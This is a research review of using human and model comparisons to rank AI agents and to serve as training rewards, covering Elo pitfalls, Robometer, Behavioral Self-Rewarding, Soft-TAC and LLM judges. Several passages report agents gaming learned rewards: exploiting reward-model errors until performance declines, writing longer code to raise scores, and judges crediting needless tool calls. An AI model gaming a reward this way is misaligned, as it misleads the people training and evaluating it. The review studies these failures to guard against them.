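RoboArena and RobotArena ∞ came closest to checking the votes independently, and the votes passed in both cases. Both projects used short tasks with a visible goal, such as moving an object to a certain place. None of these projects checked a ranking of computer or data-analysis agents, whose mistakes may be hidden in a file or a calculation, against a measure of the same tasks that came from neither the voters nor an AI model.

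*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for agents that make teaching videos, judged in three stages. An AI model scored all the entries, and then a crowd of 59 people made 246 comparisons among the ten best systems. Finally, a panel of teachers, school principals and professors ranked the top three. The AI judge could identify weak systems, but it gave the strongest ones nearly identical scores, and its ranking of them did not match people's preferences. Having the panel rank all ten systems would also have tested the crowd's ranking, but it would have cost much more.

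### Why perfect comparisons can misorder agents

As earlier examples showed, a ranking from error-free votes can differ from a ranking by average performance, and the gap can be very large. Suppose agent A earns 100 points in one attempt out of ten and nothing in the others, while agent B earns 1 point every time. A averages 10 points to B's 1, but B wins 90% of the comparisons because A usually earns nothing. On the Elo scale, B would lead by about 382 points, and more votes would only make us more confident in that lead.

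The voters are right about which agent did better each time. B might be a reasonable choice for someone who needs a modest result every day. But the win rate doesn't show that A is the better choice for someone who can run the agent many times and add up the results.

When two agents' results are spread out differently, the one that wins most comparisons can have the lower average. If agent A's results had the same spread as agent B's but were higher by a fixed amount, A would win most comparisons and also have the higher average. But occasional brilliant successes or disastrous failures can change an agent's average a lot while barely changing how many comparisons it wins.

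*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result, that there may be no single best policy if the better trajectory always wins. Policies can beat each other in a circle, as the three dice did in an earlier section. So votes can fail to pick any agent, as well as picking the wrong one as in the example of A and B. The paper's methods for finding a nearly optimal policy instead assume that judges answer somewhat randomly, with probabilities that depend on the hidden rewards.

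Randomness helps only if it has the right form. The table shows how often B would win under three assumptions about the judges.

| How judges choose | B's share of wins |
|---|---|
| The higher score always wins | 90% |
| Errors follow the Bradley–Terry model | 66% |
| The chance of winning rises in proportion to the lead | 45.5% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, when A gets nothing, as happens on nine attempts in ten, B leads by 1 point and wins only 73% of the time. When A succeeds, it leads by 99 points and wins practically every time, but a lead of 5 points would do almost as well. In the last row, each point of lead adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning, though nothing suggests that real judges behave this way. Under this rule, A's rare successes count in proportion to their size, and the agent with the higher average always wins more than half of the votes.

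It is safer to measure each attempt and average the results, as Atreya and colleagues did with their progress scores. In the example of A and B, one policy would score 100 on their scale once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise, while the other would always score 1. The votes in RoboArena still ranked the policies in nearly the same order as the averages did, which suggests that differences this extreme were uncommon among those seven policies. They may be more common among agents that work for hours, where one deleted database can outweigh many small improvements.

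## Whether scores from comparisons work as rewards

A buyer can use a roughly correct ranking of finished agents, but scores used as rewards must meet stricter conditions, because an agent in training changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The scores must extend to trajectories that nobody has compared, and they must show which steps made a trajectory good. The sizes of the gaps between scores must be sensible, particularly when the agent also receives other rewards. The scores must still match people's judgement after the agent has trained to raise them.

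People are too slow to make all the comparisons needed for training, so in many recent methods a model or an automatic rule makes them instead. The results show how well a ranking of behaviours can train an agent, but they are weaker evidence that people would agree with the ranking.

### Scoring trajectories that nobody has compared

Ranking 100 recordings gives scores only to those recordings, whereas a reward model can also score new ones. However, its scores may be badly wrong for behaviour missing from its training data. For robots, the missing behaviour is often failure, because many reward models learn only from successful demonstrations.

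Liang and colleagues designed Robometer, their reward model for robot arms, to learn from failures as well as successes. It estimates how much of the task is done at each frame of a video, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a successful demonstration, the training target for this estimate rises evenly with time, so it is 0.5 halfway through even if the robot was pausing. A failed attempt has no such target, because the robot may get close, drop the object and start again. But the attempt can still be ranked below another video in a comparison. Automatic rules made all the comparisons. Besides the two rules described earlier, a third ranks a video of the requested task above a video of a different task.

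The comparisons train a separate output of the same neural network, so they affect the progress estimates only through the layers that both outputs share. The effect was still large. The table shows results on recordings from three institutions, and none of these recordings were in the training data.

| Training signal | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts (Kendall's tau) | Gap in final reward between success and failure |
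|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons that include failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions followed successful videos about equally well, but only the comparisons taught the model to score failures lower. This matters early in training, when an agent mostly fails. On a real robot arm, a policy that started with a 20% success rate reached 85% after about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, compared with 55% using rewards from the best competing model. That model often gave the maximum score for moving the wrong object. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the difference is hard to explain by chance alone.

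Robometer may still misjudge failures unlike those in its data, and it can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

The same gap appears when people supply the comparisons. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 20,160 human votes between pairs of web applications that coding agents had built. All the applications worked well enough to open, so the models couldn't learn from the votes how to score ones that didn't. When the researchers used these models as rewards, they set the scores for such failures by hand, from −3.5 for an application that displayed nothing to −5 for an agent that submitted nothing.

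Comparing a new batch of trajectories at every training step, as self-play does, avoids the problem. In practice, the judge must then be a model or a program.

### Turning an order into a number

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh comparisons to train language models to fix software bugs. The agent makes eight attempts at each bug, and an attempt earns 1 if its fix passes the project's tests and 0 otherwise. The agent learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same bug, so if all eight fail, it learns nothing, even if some came much closer than others.

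Behavioral Self-Rewarding ranks attempts that had the same test result. The model being trained makes the comparisons. For each pair, it receives shortened records of what the agent did, without the agent's reasoning, and a known correct fix that the agent didn't have while working. It picks the better attempt and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong. The method then turns these answers into rewards.

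1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model in which a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. A small penalty keeps the scores finite.
2. It subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation.
3. It sets any result between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, so attempts near the average earn no bonus. For the others, it takes the distance beyond 0.5, divides it by 0.5, applies the tanh function, which keeps the result below 1, and restores the sign.
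4. It subtracts the average of the non-zero results from each of them, so that they add up to zero.
5. It divides them by the largest one, ignoring signs, so that the most extreme attempt has 1 or −1.
6. It multiplies by 0.15 and adds the result to the reward from the tests.

Suppose four attempts fail and the fit gives them the scores in the second column.

| Attempt | Fitted score | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 5 | Final reward |
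|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.9 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.04 |
| D | −1.3 | −0.88 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.11 |

A failed attempt can earn at most 0.15 and a successful one still earns 1, so even the highest-ranked failure earns less than a success. Wu and colleagues also tried ranking the successful attempts, but ranking only the failures worked at least as well and took fewer comparisons.

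The conversion makes the rewards safe to add to the test result by discarding most of the information about the gaps between scores. If only two attempts fail, step 2 always gives them about 0.71 and −0.71, so the winner gets 0.15 and the loser −0.15 whether the preference was slight or strong. Oddly, the best attempt can also get no bonus when it stands out from the rest. If one of five failures beats the others and those four tie, step 2 gives the winner 1.79 and the others −0.45, so step 3 leaves only the winner with a non-zero result. Step 4 then subtracts that result from itself, which leaves zero.

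Even so, the bonus improved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. The smaller of two models solved 34.7% with the bonus and 32.1% without it after the same number of training steps. The larger model solved 35.5% and 34.4%. The reported spreads come from testing one trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so the smaller of these gains could be luck. In a control experiment, the agent solved 31.0% with no bonus, 30.9% with random bonuses of the same size, and 33.2% with bonuses from the real ranking. The order of the attempts therefore seems to matter, not just variation in the rewards. But the model could see the correct fix when it ranked the attempts, so the gain may owe as much to that fix as to the model's own judgement.

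### Checking a reward before training

Before spending days on training, a designer can check whether a reward puts recordings in the same order as a person does. Muslimani and colleagues measure this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the single number that six of the practitioners in their Lunar Lander study could see. One of the researchers had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs. The designer's formula also picks a clip from each pair, the one with the higher return. If the person and the formula agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the coefficient is

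(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X is the number of pairs that only the formula rates as ties and Y the number that only the person does. A formula that agrees on 120 pairs, disagrees on 20 and ties on 8 scores 100 / √(148 × 140), or about 0.69. Full agreement scores 1 and complete disagreement −1.

The check takes seconds, and the practitioners who used it also reported about 30% less workload. But it covers only the recordings the person judged, and an agent may later behave in ways that none of them show. It also ignores how far apart the returns are, so two rewards can both score 1 and still lead an agent to take very different risks.

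Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a loss function for learning rewards, called Soft-TAC. It replaces the count of agreements with the tanh of the difference in returns, which is smooth enough to optimise. They used it in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, to learn the weight for progress along the track, and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The 1,429 comparisons came from an automatic rule that ranked the faster lap higher.

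| How the weight was set | Weight | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| By the existing reward's designers | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds |
| By the standard Bradley–Terry loss | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds |
| By Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds |

The two losses used the same comparisons but produced weights for speed that differed by a factor of 14, so the choice of loss largely determined how much speed mattered relative to everything else in the reward. The researchers attribute the difference to pairs that the reward model ordered differently from the judges. Under the standard loss, these pairs had a strong effect on the weight and cancelled out the effect of the others, but under Soft-TAC their effect fades. Like the 2017 allowance for careless judges, this helps when the judges' answers on those pairs are mistakes and does harm when they reflect something the reward's features can't express.

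The evidence from people's judgements is less clear. Agents trained on the 148 human comparisons landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with the standard loss, a difference that could be due to chance. In Hopper, the researchers converted ratings from several people into thousands of pairs per person. Agents trained on the resulting rewards earned about 1,000 points with either loss, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the environment's own reward. People may have valued something other than what the environment's reward measures, so the lower scores don't show that the learned rewards misrepresented people's preferences.

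### Giving credit to individual steps

Behavioral Self-Rewarding gives one bonus for a whole attempt, so a pointless search in a good attempt earns as much credit as the edit that nearly fixed the bug. Useful actions should appear more often in better attempts, so the agent can still learn which actions help, but only slowly, over many attempts.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares attempts at a task from a given step onwards. The agent makes eight attempts from the same starting situation. At step 50, for example, the method compares the rest of each attempt with the rest of every other attempt still running. Each attempt's action at step 50 receives the average result of that attempt's comparisons, with a win counting as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the task's own reward, which the agent did not see.

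By step 50, however, the attempts may have reached very different situations. If one delivery robot is at the customer's gate and another is lost, the first will probably win whatever it does next. Yu therefore trains a second model, a critic, to predict the result from the two situations alone, and subtracts this prediction from the actual result. If the critic predicts a 90% chance that the robot at the gate will win, that robot's expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Its reward is then 0.2 for a win and −1.8 for a loss, while the lost robot's reward for a win would be 1.8.

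The table compares these methods with two alternatives on simulated tasks. One fits a reward model to the same comparisons, and the other is SPO, which compares whole trajectories. Each number is the average final return over ten training runs.

| Task | From each step onwards | With the critic | Reward model | Whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 |
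| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 |
| Lunar Lander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 |

Step-level comparisons worked much better than whole-trajectory ones on Lunar Lander but not on Hopper, where results also varied widely between runs. The reward model did significantly worse only on Lunar Lander, where it reproduced 70% of the comparisons it had learned from, compared with 99% or more on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A designer can measure this percentage before training an agent, and a low percentage suggests that no sum of step rewards explains the comparisons well.

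An agent that learned from the actual rewards with a standard algorithm, PPO, scored 4,488 on HalfCheetah, about twice as much as the best comparison methods. This gap doesn't seem to be mainly because comparisons leave out how much better one behaviour is than another. An algorithm that resembles Yu's but used the actual returns scored only 1,622, not significantly more than the 1,481 from comparisons.

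The method also needs far more comparisons than people could make. With eight attempts running, each step of each attempt is compared with seven others, so 2 million training steps require up to 7 million comparisons. Comparing all the attempts only at every tenth step cut this by 90% with almost no loss in three of four tests, but about 700,000 comparisons remain. The agent must also be able to restart repeatedly from the same situation, which is easy in a simulator but not on a busy pavement.

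### What happens to the scores during training

A reward can fit every comparison used to train it and still fail once an agent exploits its errors, as the Pong agent of 2017 did. In one variant Yu tested, for example, a learned model supplied the credit for each action directly, instead of only correcting the observed comparisons. On HalfCheetah, this variant learned faster than any other version for about 1.2 million steps, then steadily got worse. It ended at 798, compared with 2,196 for the version that kept the observed comparisons.

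The model's accuracy stayed at about 67% throughout the decline, so a designer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy measured how well the model compared situations, but the agent was exploiting the model's errors about actions. Including a fresh comparison in every update prevented the decline, because the agent then had to win actual comparisons to earn credit.

In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the agent and the judge are the same model, so the judge changes as the agent trains. To monitor the judge, Wu and colleagues had an outside model, Kimi K2.5, repeat 200 of the comparisons every ten training steps. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, but it declined towards the end. The self-judgements may have become less reliable, or the attempts may have become more alike and harder to compare. The agent's success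 on the bug tests is somewhat reassuring, since its judgements can't affect whether a fix passes.

Web applications have no such test of quality. Chi and colleagues trained two language models to build applications, each using a different reward model learned from human votes. One reward model took only the code as input, and the other took only a recording of a program clicking around the finished application. Each language model scored higher than the other on the reward it was trained with, which we would expect whether the models were improving or exploiting errors in the reward models.

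Training on recordings did better on other measures. The model trained on them wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its applications built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the model trained on code. A reward model that is given only code tends to give longer programs higher scores, so the agent can raise its score by writing more. Among applications that worked, training on recordings also raised the win rate against the original model by 6.7 percentage points. But an automatic judge, which the researchers had calibrated against Arena's data, decided those comparisons, so the experiment doesn't establish that people preferred the new applications.

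### How well models stand in for people

Chi and colleagues also measured how well model judges predict human votes, using 6,858 pairs of web applications. For each pair, a user had described an application, tried two versions from unnamed models for one to ten minutes, and voted. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash chose the same version as the user 65.6% of the time. A screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and a recording of another model using the application for up to 30 actions raised it to 69.1%. The recordings did not make GPT 5.6 Luna more accurate. A reward model trained on earlier votes reached about 70%.

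Whether 70% is good depends on how much users disagree, and the data can't show this because each pair has only one vote. If users would split 70–30 on every pair, even a judge that always named the majority's choice would match only 70% of the votes. If they would split 90–10, 70% would be a poor result.

A model can also match most votes and still misrepresent the population. If it gives the same answer every time, it makes a 60–40 split look unanimous, and a Bradley–Terry fit to its answers would greatly exaggerate the gap in scores. The dataset also excludes ties and users from the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other European countries.

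These users judged finished applications, not the work that produced them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,171 pairs of full trajectories from agents that use software tools. A panel of models decided which trajectory in each pair was better, and the best judge tested agreed with the panel 70% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's categories.

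Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their kappa ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, or roughly 86% to 93% agreement if chance agreement was about half. This shows that people following written criteria can compare such trajectories consistently. But these figures measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the panel, so they don't show how well models can stand in for people, even in this small sample.

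Accuracy fell sharply on the longest material, and several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But few pairs are that long, and even the category with the longest trajectories averages about 6,500 tokens. When Wang and colleagues grouped the pairs by number of turns instead, general-purpose language models were right on 60% of the pairs with the fewest turns and 66% of those with more than 30. The accuracy of reward models that score each trajectory separately fell from 57% to 52%.

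Some of the errors were systematic, which is more worrying for training than random ones. Judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that just answered the question, and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to do both. The same judges can still be useful for choosing among a few attempts. In a separate test of tool use, the score rose from 48.7% to 55.1% when the best judge picked one of four attempts at each task, about half the gain that perfect choices would have given. But an agent has far less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors when the judge is choosing among four attempts than it does over thousands of training steps.

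Yu used a model judge for training as well as testing. In a first test, two Gemini models judged written descriptions of simulated Moon landings. They agreed with the task's reward on about 65% of pairs when they compared two descriptions directly, and on 55% to 57% when they gave each description a mark, partly because about half the marks were tied. The reward also penalised many landers that were standing still on both legs when time ran out, because their engines were still firing slightly, which the judges' instructions never mentioned. This explains some of the remaining disagreement.

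Yu then required the agent to finish on the left half of the landing pad, which the usual reward ignores. Before training, the judge picked the left-hand landing in 98% of the relevant pairs, but every attempt in the first five training runs ended in a crash. Early in training, almost all comparisons are between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speed and leg contact that would show which crash was closer to a landing. Once the descriptions included these details, 97% to 100% of the attempts that didn't crash finished on the left in every run. But only 27% of all attempts landed, compared with 92% when a program made the comparisons from the true goal. The judge was still close to guessing when two crashes were nearly equal, and an agent learning to land produces many such pairs.
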